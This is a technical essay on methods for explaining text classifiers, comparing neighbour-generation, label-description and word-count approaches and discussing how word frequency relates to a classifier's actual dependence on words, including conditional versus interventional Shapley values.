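Chaffin and Delaunay's other argument, that the available data may not reveal a subtle bias, applies even when the auditor has suitable texts. If a decision word occurs in one text per 1,000, a sample of 500 texts has a 61% chance of missing it, yet a classifier that processes a million texts a year would encounter it about 1,000 times. A larger sample easily prevents chance omissions like this, since 5,000 texts would miss the word less than 1% of the time.

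More texts of the same kind do not help if future inputs will differ from the ones at hand. Spammers change their vocabulary, for example, and a hospital may release only the records of patients who consented. An investigator then has good reason to look beyond the real texts, but needs to decide how far to go.

### Generating neighbours of a real text

A method that starts from a real text can still give the classifier unrealistic ones. LIME deletes words from the original, so most of its altered copies are fragments. Short texts also allow few distinct copies, since a review title with eight distinct words has only 255 possible deletions. Several methods start from a real text but use a generator to write new texts that resemble it.

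One of them, xSPELLS, works much like Therapy, but for a single text. *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples* (Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues, 2023) describes it as using an autoencoder, a network that compresses a text into a short list of numbers and reconstructs a text from such a list. xSPELLS randomly changes the original text's numbers, turns the results back into texts, and has the classifier label them. It then fits a decision tree to the labels and reports example texts from each class along with their most frequent words.

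The classifier labelled "i love this story" positive. The most frequent words in its positive neighbours were "love", "story" and "beautiful". "Story" was also the most frequent word in the negative neighbours, so a reader can see that it is neutral. Therapy uses the same comparison between classes to filter out common words.

The word counts can also be useless. *XPROAX* (Cai, Zimek and Ntoutsi, 2021) ran xSPELLS on "excellent sta for beginning french students", another positive title. The positive neighbours included "old and errors", and the top words were "within", "num" (a placeholder for a number) and "days". For the same title with a different classifier, *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation* (2024) reports the more sensible words "excellent", "best" and "students". Cai and colleagues object that the frequencies are not directly connected to the surrogate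 model or to the sentiment a word expresses.

XPROAX, their own method, searches for neighbours more carefully and scores words differently. It begins with real texts that resemble the original but have the opposite label. It uses an autoencoder to generate texts that lie between pairs of these, and then texts between the results and the original. The closest texts with the opposite label become the starting points for the next round. When the search ends, XPROAX fits a linear regression to the classifier's outputs, giving more weight to texts closer to the original.

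The regression covers words in the original text and what Cai and colleagues call extrinsic words, those that occur only in its neighbours. In one example, replacing "not" in "would not recommend" with the extrinsic word "definitely" changed the classifier's label from negative to positive. But this edit also removed "not", so it doesn't show how much of the change was due to "definitely".

A more convincing example comes from XPROA, the 2023 version of the method. For the review "the desserts were very bland", XPROA listed "good", "sausage" and "rooms" as extrinsic words. The classifier labelled "the sausage were very good" negative, and gave "the rooms were very good" a positive probability of only 0.56, compared with more than 0.9 for the same sentence about desserts or beers. In the training data, "sausage" and "rooms" each occurred fewer than 20 times in 20,000 reviews. "Rooms" was twice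 as common in negative reviews as in positive ones, and "sausage" more than four times as common. XPROA had found two accidental decision words that were not in the review it was explaining. Therapy, with only 3,000 texts per class, would probably miss words this rare.

In a broader test, Cai and colleagues edited texts as each explanation suggested, masking words that supported the label and repeating or inserting words that opposed it. Averaged over the test texts, the probability of the original label fell by 0.50 to 0.83 with XPROA, 0.20 to 0.51 with LIME and 0.11 to 0.29 with xSPELLS, depending on the dataset and classifier. The researchers acknowledge that XPROA has an advantage here because it can insert extrinsic words. The drop per edit was much closer, and LIME's was larger in one of the four combinations of dataset and classifier.

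XPROA's results depend heavily on its generator. When Cai and colleagues switched to a different kind of autoencoder, the drop for one classifier shrank from 0.57 to 0.33, and the neighbours for "stay the hell away from this book" included the unrelated sentence "where s roy with the rest?"

Because of this, they also built XPROB, which does not use a neural generator. XPROB takes real texts with the opposite label and gradually works the original's words into them, choosing each position by how often neighbouring words occur together in a collection of real texts. Its sentences are clumsier than XPROA's, but it did about as well in the editing test. It also gave the most consistent explanations when the researchers put the same adjective and noun into five similar sentences. LIME came third of the four methods, and XPROA last.

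These methods need far more data than LIME. Cai and colleagues trained each generator on 200,000 texts from the classifier's domain, and XPROB used a collection of 20,000, although 5,000 gave almost the same results. The texts averaged only eight or nine words, and it is unclear how well the search would work on a full news article. Each explanation also covers only one text, so finding words like "sausage" across a whole domain would require many explanations and a way to combine them without discarding rare words.

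## The case for describing the samples by meaning instead of words

A word list suits a classifier that adds up word weights, as logistic regression does. A neural classifier converts the whole text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is usually similar for texts with similar meanings, and computes its class probabilities from the embedding. A neural complaint detector may respond similarly to "it arrived broken", "dead out of the box" and "the screen won't turn on". All three describe a faulty product, but they have no word in common, so a word list can't show this. The list might contain "broken", "dead" and "screen", each with a modest weight, and the reader would have to guess the connection.

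On this view, a word list is too fine-grained a summary, and the investigator should describe what the sampled texts mean. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) similarly argues that older ways of comparing sets of texts, such as counting words and short phrases, typically produce word lists that need further interpretation.

### How Label Forensics works

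Label Forensics, the method that Du and colleagues proposed, has five steps.

To collect sentences, a program works through WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning, from the most abstract words down to specific ones. A language model writes a sentence for each word, and the program files the sentence under the label the classifier gives it. This is unsteered sampling with topics taken from a dictionary, so the sentences cover a wider range of subjects than a language model usually would. Some labels still get too few sentences. For example, one of the test classifiers detects jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety rules, and few dictionary words lead to one. For such labels, the program also tries related words and paraphrases, and the researchers add a collection of harmful sentences, which their language model was bad at producing.

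**Paraphrasing.** An encoder turns a sentence x into an embedding, the program adds random noise, and a decoder turns the result back into a sentence:

x′ = Dec(Enc(x) + δ), with δ drawn from N(0, α²I)

The number α sets the amount of noise. A little noise might turn "The meal was surprisingly delicious" into "The food was unexpectedly tasty", while a lot might turn it into a sentence about something else.

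The program finds each sentence's radius, which is the largest α at which at least a set share of its paraphrases, such as 70%, keep the label. Suppose it searches between 0 and 0.8. At 0.4, 18 of 20 paraphrases keep the label, so it tries 0.6. Only 12 keep it there, so it tries 0.5, and it keeps halving the range until the range is tiny. A sentence with a large radius lies well inside the region of meaning that the classifier assigns to the label.

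**Choosing prototypes.** Each sentence s gets the score

R(s) = α(s) + λ · cos(z, c) + γ · (1 − max cos(z, c′))

Here z is the embedding of s, c is the average embedding of the label's sentences, and the maximum runs over the averages c′ of the other labels. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The constants λ and γ weight the last two terms. The program keeps the sentences with the highest total score as the label's prototypes.

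Du and colleagues want the prototypes to cover the label's full range of meanings. The score does little to ensure this, because its second term favours sentences close to the average, and a sentence's score does not depend on which others the program keeps. If a spam label covers both fake prizes and fake invoices, all the prototypes could be about prizes.

A language model reads the prototypes and proposes short descriptions. An entailment model, which estimates whether one statement follows from another, then compares each description with each prototype. A description's score is the share of prototypes for which the entailment model's confidence is at least 0.6.

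### Label consistency

Du and colleagues tried the method on five neural classifiers. To measure label consistency, they drew 100 sentences from each label's reconstructed region and counted how many the classifier assigned to that label. The average was 96.0% for spam, 95.5% for toxicity, 92.0% for jailbreaks, 91.1% for seven emotions and 86.6% for five levels of sentiment.

These figures are high by design, since the program sets each radius so that most paraphrases keep the label. Some labels are also easy to get. The jailbreak detector's label for harmless prompts reached 100%, but almost any sentence about everyday life might get that label. The jailbreak label reached 84%.

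Paraphrases of the prototypes always kept their label, although they shared little wording (Self-BLEU was between 0.16 and 0.28). This is more direct evidence about whether classifiers respond to meaning, but the program had chosen the prototypes partly because paraphrasing didn't change their labels. A fairer test would be to paraphrase ordinary emails and reviews and count how often the label changes.

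### The undocumented classifier

In the case study on the undocumented Hugging Face model, the sentences for label 0 included "The company's new policy is quite nasty to employees", and those for label 1 included descriptions of a surprisingly delicious meal and a man whose optimism made him a joy to be around. Du and colleagues concluded that the model classifies sentiment, with 0 for negative and 1 for positive.

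The researchers then compared the embeddings of these sentences with those for every label of the five known classifiers. Label 0 was closest to "very negative", with a cosine similarity of 0.36, and label 1 to "very positive", with 0.32. They say this confirms their reading, but the margins are small. Label 0 also had a similarity of 0.31 with legitimate mail, and label 1 had 0.28 with anger, which is hard to reconcile with positive sentiment.

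The sentences are better evidence than the similarities. A skeptic could test the conclusion by running the model on a few hundred reviews with known star ratings and seeing whether its labels correspond to the ratings. Checking a guess about a classifier's task is much easier than coming up with one, and Label Forensics supplied the guess without any documentation or training data.

### Do the descriptions fit?

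For the five known classifiers, a reader can compare the descriptions with the labels' real meanings:

| Classifier | Label | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Anger | anger, hatred |
| Emotion | Joy | joy, cheerfulness |
| Emotion | Neutral | standards, balance |
| Sentiment | Very negative | theft, fraud |
| Sentiment | Very positive | successful, happiness |
| Spam | Legitimate mail | brightness, cleanliness |
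| Spam | Spam | irrationality, trustlessness |
| Jailbreak | Harmless prompt | brightness, relaxation |
| Jailbreak | Jailbreak | fulfillment, prerequisites |
| Toxicity | Toxic | irrationality, harm |

The descriptions match the emotion labels well, except for "neutral". "Theft, fraud" is misleading because it suggests a classifier of crime reports. Hardly anyone would guess "legitimate mail" from "brightness, cleanliness", or "jailbreak" from "fulfillment, prerequisites". Du and colleagues call the jailbreak description less precise but still informative, and say it captures the general intent of such prompts, which is generous. They could test this claim by asking people to match shuffled descriptions to the real labels.

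"Brightness" describes both legitimate mail and harmless prompts, and "irrationality" describes both spam and toxic text, although these labels belong to three different classifiers. All three may treat pleasant sentences as harmless, or "brightness" may appear because of how the program generated the texts, like "ve" on Therapy's word lists. The sentences were generated from dictionary words, so the spam filter had to label even a pleasant sentence about a clean kitchen, which looks nothing like an email.

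The entailment check can't detect this because it uses only one label's prototypes at a time. Suppose 70% of the prototypes for legitimate mail entail "something pleasant", and so do 65% of those for spam, which often mentions prizes and gifts. The description would score 0.70 for legitimate mail, although it barely distinguishes the two labels.

High label consistency doesn't make a description more credible either. Suppose a spam filter reacts only to the word "free". The program collects "Claim your free prize today", and the paraphrases include "Your free gift is waiting" and "Pick up a free reward now". Label consistency is 100%. A language model describes the sentences as "offers of rewards", and they all entail that description. But the filter lets "You have won a reward" through and blocks "Are you free on Tuesday?"

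In this example, label consistency correctly shows that the filter classifies these sentences as spam. But it would have been 100% for any description the language model wrote, because the calculation uses only the sentences and their labels. To find out whether the filter uses the described meaning or the word "free", an investigator needs some texts that offer rewards without that word and some that contain it but offer nothing.

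### Stating how two sets of texts differ

Comparing classes deals with part of the problem. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022), the language model GPT-3 reads five texts from each of two sets and completes the sentence "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". Repeating this with different texts gives 60 candidate descriptions. For each description, a second model, the verifier, judges which text fits it better in 400 random pairs with one text from each set. A description that doesn't help tell the sets apart scores about 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

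The researchers tested the system on 54 classification datasets whose positive class already had a description written by people. They counted a success if one of the system's top five descriptions had the same or nearly the same meaning as the human one. The smaller version of GPT-3 succeeded on 7% of the datasets without the verifier and on 31% with it. Fine-tuning raised this to 61%, and a larger GPT-3 reached 76%.

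Sometimes the system's description was better than the human one. One popular dataset supposedly separates subjective from objective sentences. The system described the "objective" class as plot summaries of films and the "subjective" class as quotes from film reviews, which is how the dataset's creators had collected the sentences. A word list for this dataset would probably contain names and verbs from film plots, and the reader would still have to work out what they had in common.

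Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, let the user state what kind of difference matters and defined a description's validity as

V(h) = (average of T(h, x) over set A) − (average of T(h, x) over set B)

where T(h, x) is how certain people are that description h is true of text x. In the earlier example of the two kinds of mail, "something pleasant" would have a validity of only about 0.70 − 0.65 = 0.05.

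Human judgements are expensive, so the system estimates V with a language model. On the findings that people also judged, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the human scores, but they could be far too high. For the finding that reviews of Air Canada's low-cost subsidiary more often mention a lack of legroom, the model's estimate was 0.38 and the human score was 0.16. The system produced 3,296 findings on real data. The researchers had people check only 21 of them, chosen partly because they seemed likely to pass, and 13 passed.

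They also built 300 artificial problems in which two sets of texts differed in a known way that mattered to the user and in a more obvious way that didn't. Their best version, which used GPT-4 to propose the descriptions, identified the right difference 27% of the time, compared with 8% without the validity check.

### Newer versions of the idea

More recent systems use stronger language models, and some use stricter tests. Most of the systems described below compare the outputs of two language models, but the same procedure could compare texts from two classes of a classifier.

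*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a method based on sparse autoencoders, networks that break a language model's internal numbers into features people can often interpret, such as "polite refusal". A language model judges whether each document has a proposed property, and the method accepts the property as a real difference if its rates in the two sets differ by more than 1%. This requirement is weak because, with 500 documents in each set and a property that occurs in 10% of them, chance alone typically produces a difference of about two percentage points.

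Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, use a much stricter test. One language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from the two models being compared and states a difference. Another reads that statement and a new answer, without knowing which model wrote the answer, and rates which model the answer fits better. The researchers accept the statement only if these ratings separate the two models after correcting for the number of statements tested. The test can reject every proposed statement. When they compared a model altered to forget Harry Potter with the original, using prompts about personality and values, none of the 135 statements passed.

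Pope and colleagues tested the procedure on cases where they knew the answer. They instructed one copy of a model to adopt a persona and gave the other copy no such instruction. For each of 36 personas, they ran the procedure on prompts about 35 other subjects. It recovered every persona from at least one subject, and from 65% of the subjects on average.

Nearly all the remaining statements also passed the blind test, although they did not name the persona. Their average AUC was 0.90, compared with 0.96 for the correct ones. AUC is the probability that a random answer from one model is rated above a random answer from the other, so guessing would give 0.5. A statement can therefore predict well which model wrote an answer and still miss the difference the researchers introduced, usually because it names a related but less specific trait. Pope and colleagues warn that parts of a validated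 statement may not be causally accurate.

Descriptions also differ in how abstract they are. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) compares a method that has a language model describe differences with one based on sparse autoencoders. Both detected that a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables than the stable version. The language model's description, "uses tables to present organized and structured information", is easier to understand. The autoencoder method described the difference as more pipe and hyphen characters, which draw such tables in plain text, and this is easier to check.

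Neither method found a difference that barely showed in the texts. The researchers also tried both on a model from an earlier study, trained to assume that its user was a woman. The methods reported shorter and poorer answers but missed the assumption, which the model never stated in the sample. A language model that describes texts has the same limit as a program that counts words, because both depend on what the sample contains.

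### Counting words that stand for features

*TExplain* (Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2023) combines descriptions with word counts to study image classifiers. It starts with the features that a classifier computes for an image just before choosing a class. A small network, the translator, converts these features into input for a language model, which writes 1,000 sentences of 20 to 30 words about them. The method then counts the words to find the most frequent ones. The researchers trained only the translator, on 14 million captioned images, and left the classifier and the language model unchanged.

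For images of fish, the word "water" was more prominent than words for the fish, and "man" was also common, probably because many of the photographs show anglers with their catch. Such words could reveal that a classifier relies on the background. To test this, the researchers used images in which a patch of background covered the main object. The classifier still labelled one of them "steam locomotive", and the frequent words included "smoke", "train" and "track". The background was therefore enough to produce the label, but the test doesn't show whether the smoke or the track mattered more.

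The words may also describe the picture more than the classifier's decision. Taghanaki and colleagues ran TExplain on a classifier of water birds and land birds. "Water" dominated for the water birds in the training images, while "grass" and "tree" appeared for those in the test images, which included water birds on land. The classifier was the same, so the difference came from the images. Features can contain information that the classifier's last step ignores, and a translator trained on captions will tend to include it in its output. The language model may also add a word like "track" because it often follows "train". The researchers argue that counting words over many sentences reduces such errors, but they recommend further checks for the language model's biases.

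Their best evidence comes from using the words to alter training images. They selected the training images whose top word was not "bird", a little over a quarter of the total. They covered the region of each image that matched its top word, then trained the classifier further on these images. Accuracy on the hardest group of birds rose from 89.8% to 95.6%, compared with 91.7% after covering random regions. Covering the matching regions seems to have helped, but the size of the gain is uncertain because these figures are averages of only three runs with large variation.

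### The reply for words

Words are easier to count reliably than descriptions. A program can count "refund" in a million emails without error and with little computation, but someone has to judge whether each email "shows trustlessness", and people may disagree. Kempf and colleagues could confirm the Gemini finding by searching for table symbols. They found tables in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's.

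An investigator can also delete or replace a word and see whether the output changes. For example, in a 2022 study by Zhong and colleagues, their system described the spam class of a dataset of text messages as having more hyperlinks. To test whether hyperlinks influenced classifiers, they gave ten of their own research messages containing web addresses to a neural classifier trained on the dataset. It labelled all ten as spam. After they removed the addresses, it labelled all ten as legitimate, which is a clear result, though from a small sample.

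That test was possible because an investigator can cut a hyperlink out of a text, much like a word. The researchers add that a simple rule would detect hyperlinks more reliably than their verifier did. An investigator can't cut "irrationality" out of an email in the same way. They would have to rewrite the email, which would change many words at once, and any of those changes might cause a new label.

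Replacing single words has the opposite weakness. If the complaint detector responds to the idea of a faulty product, changing "broken" to "blue" may not change the label of a review that also says "the screen won't turn on". The test would then show no effect for "broken", even though the word may decide the label in a shorter review.

A description can show which words to change together. Given "complaints about faulty products", an investigator could find the phrases that express such complaints in a sample of reviews, replace all of them in each review with neutral phrases of similar length, and compare the class probabilities before and after. Replacing an equal number of unrelated phrases would show how much of the change comes from editing alone. If the faulty-product edits have no larger effect than these, either the description is wrong or the investigator missed some of the phrases.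 Rereading the edited reviews should help to tell which.

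## Whether a word's frequency shows its influence on the classifier

Therapy infers a word's influence from its frequency in the steered texts, whereas editing a text and rerunning the classifier measures influence directly. The inference is most likely to hold if every steered text is an exact sample from the class-conditional distribution, so this section starts with that case.

### What a frequency ratio measures

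Chaffin and Delaunay give no formula for the link between frequency and importance. But the ratio introduced for weighted unsteered texts applies here too, and under exact sampling it follows from the definitions of a word's frequency in class c and in unsteered text:

f(w|c) = Σ p(x) · D(c|x) / Z

f(w) = Σ p(x)

Both sums run over the texts that contain w. Dividing the first sum by the second gives the average class probability of those texts, and Z is the average class probability of all texts. So

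f(w|c) / f(w) = E[D(c|x) | w present] / E[D(c|x)]

where E stands for an average under the language model. The ratio therefore measures association, and only association under the language model that supplies p(x).

Suppose a classifier's output depends on a single word. It gives a review a 0.9 probability of being positive if the review contains "great" and 0.3 if it doesn't. The language model writes "great" in 10% of its texts and "friends" in another 10%, and 40% of the texts with "friends" also contain "great". The average class probability is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36. Texts with "great" average 0.9, so the ratio for "great" is 0.9 / 0.36 = 2.5. Texts with "friends" average 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54, so the ratio for "friends" is 0.54 / 0.36 = 1.5, even though replacing "friends" with any word other than "great" doesn't change the classifier's output.

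Comparing word frequencies between the classes does not remove the problem. "Friends" occurs in 15% of the positive texts and about 7% of the negative ones, so it still looks like a positive word. A word that is equally common with and without "great" would have the same frequency in both classes, so the comparison would remove it. The comparison therefore corrects for how common a word is, as Chaffin and Delaunay intended, but not for which words accompany it.

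A word can also influence the classifier and still have a frequency ratio of 1. Suppose a rare word, "sturdy", raises the probability slightly, from 0.3 to 0.36, and the language model never writes "sturdy" in the same text as "great". Texts with "sturdy" then average 0.36, the same as texts in general, so the ratio is 1. A list sorted by frequency ratio would put "friends", which has no influence, above "sturdy".

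*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) defines several ways in which a feature can be irrelevant. "Friends" is irrelevant in the functional sense, because the classifier's output never depends on it, but not in the marginal statistical sense, because it is not independent of the label. "Sturdy" is irrelevant in the marginal statistical sense but not in the functional sense. The paper treats these definitions as answers to different scientific questions and warns against treating methods that target different definitions as interchangeable.

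A third notion of influence is how much a word adds once all the other words are known. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls this conditional importance and contrasts it with marginal importance, which can be substantial for a variable that is merely correlated with the signal. In the example, checking a text for "friends" can reduce the expected squared error of a guess at its class probability by about 11%, but it doesn't help someone who already knows whether the text contains "great".

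### What the regression adds

Therapy's last step is a regression on all the words together, which estimates each word's association with the class given the other words. If the sampling is exact, this can fix the problem with "friends", because the language model's probability cancels when two classes are compared, as the algebra for whole texts showed. With equal numbers of texts from each class, the log-odds that a text came from the positive class therefore equal the classifier's log-odds plus a constant.

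If the classifier is a logistic regression over words, its log-odds are exactly its score z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, so a surrogate with the same inputs converges to the true weights as the number of texts grows, although its constant b will differ. With more than two classes, the surrogate recovers the differences between the classes' weights for each pair.

In the example, 3,000 exact samples from each class would contain about these numbers of texts:

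| Words in the text | Positive texts | Negative texts | Positive texts per negative text |
|---|---|---|---|
| "great" and "friends" | 300 | 19 | 16 |
| "great" only | 450 | 28 | 16 |
| "friends" only | 150 | 197 | 0.76 |
| neither | 2,100 | 2,756 | 0.76 |

The first and third rows add up to 450 positive texts that contain "friends" and only 216 negative ones, so a plain count would wrongly suggest that "friends" influences the classifier. But the ratio of positive to negative texts is 16 among texts with "great" and 0.76 among texts without it, whether or not they contain "friends". The regression therefore gives "great" a weight of log(16 / 0.76) = 3.04, the true value, and "friends" a weight of zero.

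So there is a better case for Therapy than the argument from frequency, but it depends on the regression step, which does not require steering. Unsteered texts give the same weights if the investigator draws each text's label at random according to the classifier's probabilities.

### Where the recovery fails

The result depends on several conditions, and Therapy does not meet all of them.

The first departure is that a tree search does not sample from the class-conditional distribution. Some of the resulting distortion is harmless. If the search only exaggerated the class, for instance by drawing texts in proportion to p(x)·D(c|x)², every weight would double and their order would stay the same. A bias that affects only one class does more damage. Suppose the search produces extra thank-you messages when it generates positive texts, so that 60% of the positive texts with "great" mention friends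 instead of 40%. Among texts with "great", the ratio of positive to negative texts then rises from 16 to 24 for those that mention friends and falls from 16 to 11 for those that don't. The regression cannot separate this effect of the language model from the classifier's behavior, so it gives "friends" a positive weight.

The surrogate's features must also cover everything in the text that the classifier can use. Both of the positive sample texts that Chaffin and Delaunay print contain smileys, but software that produces fragments like "ve" generally discards punctuation. If a classifier responds to smileys and the surrogate doesn't count them, the surrogate will give weight to words that tend to appear near them. The effect can be large. In the example, a surrogate that left out "great" would give "friends" a weight of 0.82.

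Tf-idf causes a milder version of this problem if the classifier and the surrogate compute it from different collections. A word found in one of every 100 reviews but only one of every 1,000 generated texts has an idf factor of about 5.6 in the first collection and 7.9 in the second. The word then needs a smaller weight in the surrogate to have the same effect on the score, and this smaller weight can change its place in the ranking.

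Regularisation, the penalty on large weights that most software applies, can move weight from a decision word to its companions. Suppose two words always occur together and the classifier uses only one of them, with a weight of 3. The data cannot show which one it uses. A penalty on the squares of the weights favours giving each word 1.5, because the squares then add up to 4.5 instead of 9. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes the same behaviour in Elastic Net, a regression whose penalty includes the squares, which spreads credit among correlated features. Lasso, which penalises only the absolute values, tends to select a few features from each correlated group. Neither method is reliable for finding decision words, because Elastic Net can give credit to their companions and Lasso may select the wrong member of the group.

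Even with exact sampling, the estimated weights of rare words are unreliable. With 3,000 texts per class, the estimated weight of "friends" has a standard error of about 0.1. For a word that is 100 times rarer but otherwise similar, the standard error is about 1, so its estimated weight could easily be 1 when its true weight is 0. A word that the language model never writes gets no estimate.

Finally, the classifier may not add up word weights. Suppose "good" raises a neural classifier's log-odds by 2, except after "not", where it lowers them by 2. If 10% of its uses follow "not", its average effect is 1.6. If half do, the average is zero. A surrogate over single words gives "good" one weight, roughly this average, which describes neither use. Including two-word phrases would help with "not good", but not with "not very good" or sarcasm.

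### Why a linear glass box is a favourable test

Chaffin and Delaunay tested Therapy only on logistic regressions, so their surrogate had the same form as the classifier and negation could not distort its results. Investigating a linear classifier doesn't require 3,000 texts per class. If it uses plain word counts, two runs are enough to find a word's weight, which is the difference in the classifier's log-odds between a text with the word and the same text without it.

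Therapy's correlations of 0.27 to 0.49 with the true weights are low by that standard. But all six are clearly different from zero, so the steered texts do carry information about which words the classifier uses and how strongly. Negation and other interactions cannot explain the shortfall, so most of it must come from the texts, the word features or the fitting. A neural classifier would add interactions to these problems.

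The correlations also leave out words like "friends", because they cover only words whose true weight was above 1. A method could rank all of these correctly and still put 50 irrelevant words among them without lowering its correlation. A method that perfectly separated decision words from all others could also get a low correlation if it ranked the decision words poorly. Precision, the share of listed words that are true top words, measures false alarms better, and Therapy had lower precision than LIME and SHAP when those methods had suitable texts.

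"Friends" is eighth on Therapy's list for positive reviews, ahead of "fun", "easy" and "awesome", and "family" is twentieth. The classifier may use both words, since a satisfied customer might well write about buying a second one for friends or family. But the steered texts read like friendly forum comments, so the words may equally be there because of the language model. To find out, an investigator could replace "friends" with "neighbours" in every steered text that contains it and run the classifier again. This would take at most a few thousand runs, compared with about 15 million to generate the texts for one class.

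### Should explanations respect correlations between words?

Researchers who work on SHAP have argued about a similar problem since 2019. SHAP needs to know the classifier's output when only some of the features are present, and the absent features have to take some value. One option is to draw their values from cases that resemble the one at hand, so that they fit the features that are present. This gives conditional Shapley values. The other option is to draw them without regard to the features that are present, which gives interventional Shapley values:

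Conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two agree only when the features are independent, and words in a text are not.

For a text containing both "great" and "friends", the output is 0.9, which is 0.54 above the average of 0.36. Interventional Shapley values assign all 0.54 to "great". Conditional Shapley values assign 0.45 to "great" and 0.09 to "friends", because knowing only that a text contains "friends" raises its expected class probability from 0.36 to 0.54. This expected probability is also the numerator of the frequency ratio, so a plain word count behaves like conditional Shapley values.

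In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for breaking the correlations. They consider a function that returns its first input and ignores its second, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, on data where the two inputs are always equal and are 0 or 1 equally often. When both are 1, the conditional method gives each input a credit of 0.25, which they consider plainly wrong for the second input. In their view, an explanation concerns cause and effect inside the program, where the inputs cause the output however they are related in the outside world. It should therefore measure what happens to the output when someone sets one input by hand, which leaves the others unchanged.

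They also ran experiments with linear functions. In one, they repeatedly picked four of the 561 features in a dataset of smartphone movement recordings and trained a linear model to predict one from the other three. The interventional values were closer to the correct ones, but the definitions almost guaranteed this result. The researchers define the correct value for a feature as its coefficient times its distance from the mean, and Chen and colleagues give the same formula for the interventional Shapley value of a linear model. The experiment therefore adds no support to the argument from causation.

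Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, defend the conditional version. Their first objection to the interventional version is that mixing features from different cases produces inputs unlike the model's training data, on which it may behave erratically. They built a dataset of points with 20 features that normally agree, but in 1% of the points the first five features disagreed with the rest. An outlier detector found all of these points. The researchers counted an explanation as wrong unless it gave those five features the five highest values. The interventional explanations were wrong for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, because mixing points created new outliers. The conditional explanations had a much lower error rate.

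Their second objection is that an interventional explanation can hide discrimination. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The altered network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data, presumably because other features reveal a person's sex. Its interventional value for sex was zero, but the conditional values were similar for both networks.

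The same thing could happen with text. Suppose a program that screens job applications ignores "she" but marks down applications that mention netball. Changing "she" to "he" would not affect the output, but a word count would show that "she" is more common in the rejected applications. The word count is more useful for some purposes. Demographic parity, a common standard of fairness, requires predictions to be independent of a protected attribute such as sex, and Raskutti and colleagues point out that this is a condition on association, not influence. An auditor applying this standard has reason to care about "she", although repairing the program would require finding "netball".

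Chen and colleagues argue that neither version is better in general. In one test, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and changed up to ten of them, in order, to their average values. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk far more than following the conditional one, which gave credit to features whose coefficients had little effect on the prediction. In another test, they simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes out of 1,000, plus noise, and fitted a Lasso. The conditional ranking found more of the 40, because the Lasso had left out some of them and used correlated genes instead.

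The two cases differ in what the user wants to explain. The loan applicant has to deal with the bank's model, so the explanation should be "true to the model". The biologist wants to understand the disease and would accept a different model. Chen and colleagues think that most applications of explainable AI are like the loan example. The search for decision words is too, because a decision word is by definition one that changes this classifier's output.

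*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes account of causal relations among the features themselves. According to the paper, the causal answer is the same as the interventional one if the features are correlated only because they share a common cause. That is probably true of "great" and "friends", since a writer in a warm mood is likely to use both, so "friends" would again get no credit.

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, go further than Frye and colleagues in the other direction. Suppressor variables influence a model's predictions although they are independent of the outcome it predicts. A model may use one to cancel out noise in another variable. Gjølbye and colleagues regard credit for suppressors as a false positive and propose a method that reduces it. Reducing this credit makes sense for a doctor who wants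 to learn about a disease, but an investigator who wants to know which words can change a classifier's output would be wrong to leave out a suppressor.

In practice, interventional values seem to have become more popular. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used version of SHAP for decision trees, use them by default, although other software offers conditional values. Interventional values are the right default for decision words, but the objection about unrealistic inputs still applies, because drawing the other words of a review at random would produce gibberish.

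### Replacing words with a language model

One way to keep texts realistic is to leave the rest of the text alone and let a language model choose a substitute for a single word. OLM does this. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, define the relevance of word xᵢ as

r(xᵢ) = D(c|x) − Σ p_LM(x̂ᵢ | rest of x) · D(c | x with x̂ᵢ in place of xᵢ)

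The sum is over possible replacements x̂ᵢ, weighted by their probabilities under a language model. Harbecke and Alt used BERT, which predicts a missing word from the words on both sides. They avoided deleting words because a classifier may react to bad grammar. If it tends to call ungrammatical sentences negative, deleting "a" from "It's a masterpiece" might lower the positive probability, as deleting "masterpiece" does.

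OLM largely avoids the mistake with "friends". When it replaces "friends", it leaves the rest of the text unchanged, including "great", so the output does not change unless the substitute is itself "great".

Harbecke and Alt compared OLM with deletion on three tasks, using RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, as the classifier. For each sentence they computed the correlation between the two methods' scores for its words, then averaged over sentences. The average was 0.60 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 0.52 for the sentiment of film reviews, and 0.25 for judging whether sentences are grammatical. One would expect the methods to disagree most on the last task, because deleting a word often makes a sentence ungrammatical and BERT's substitutes usually don't.

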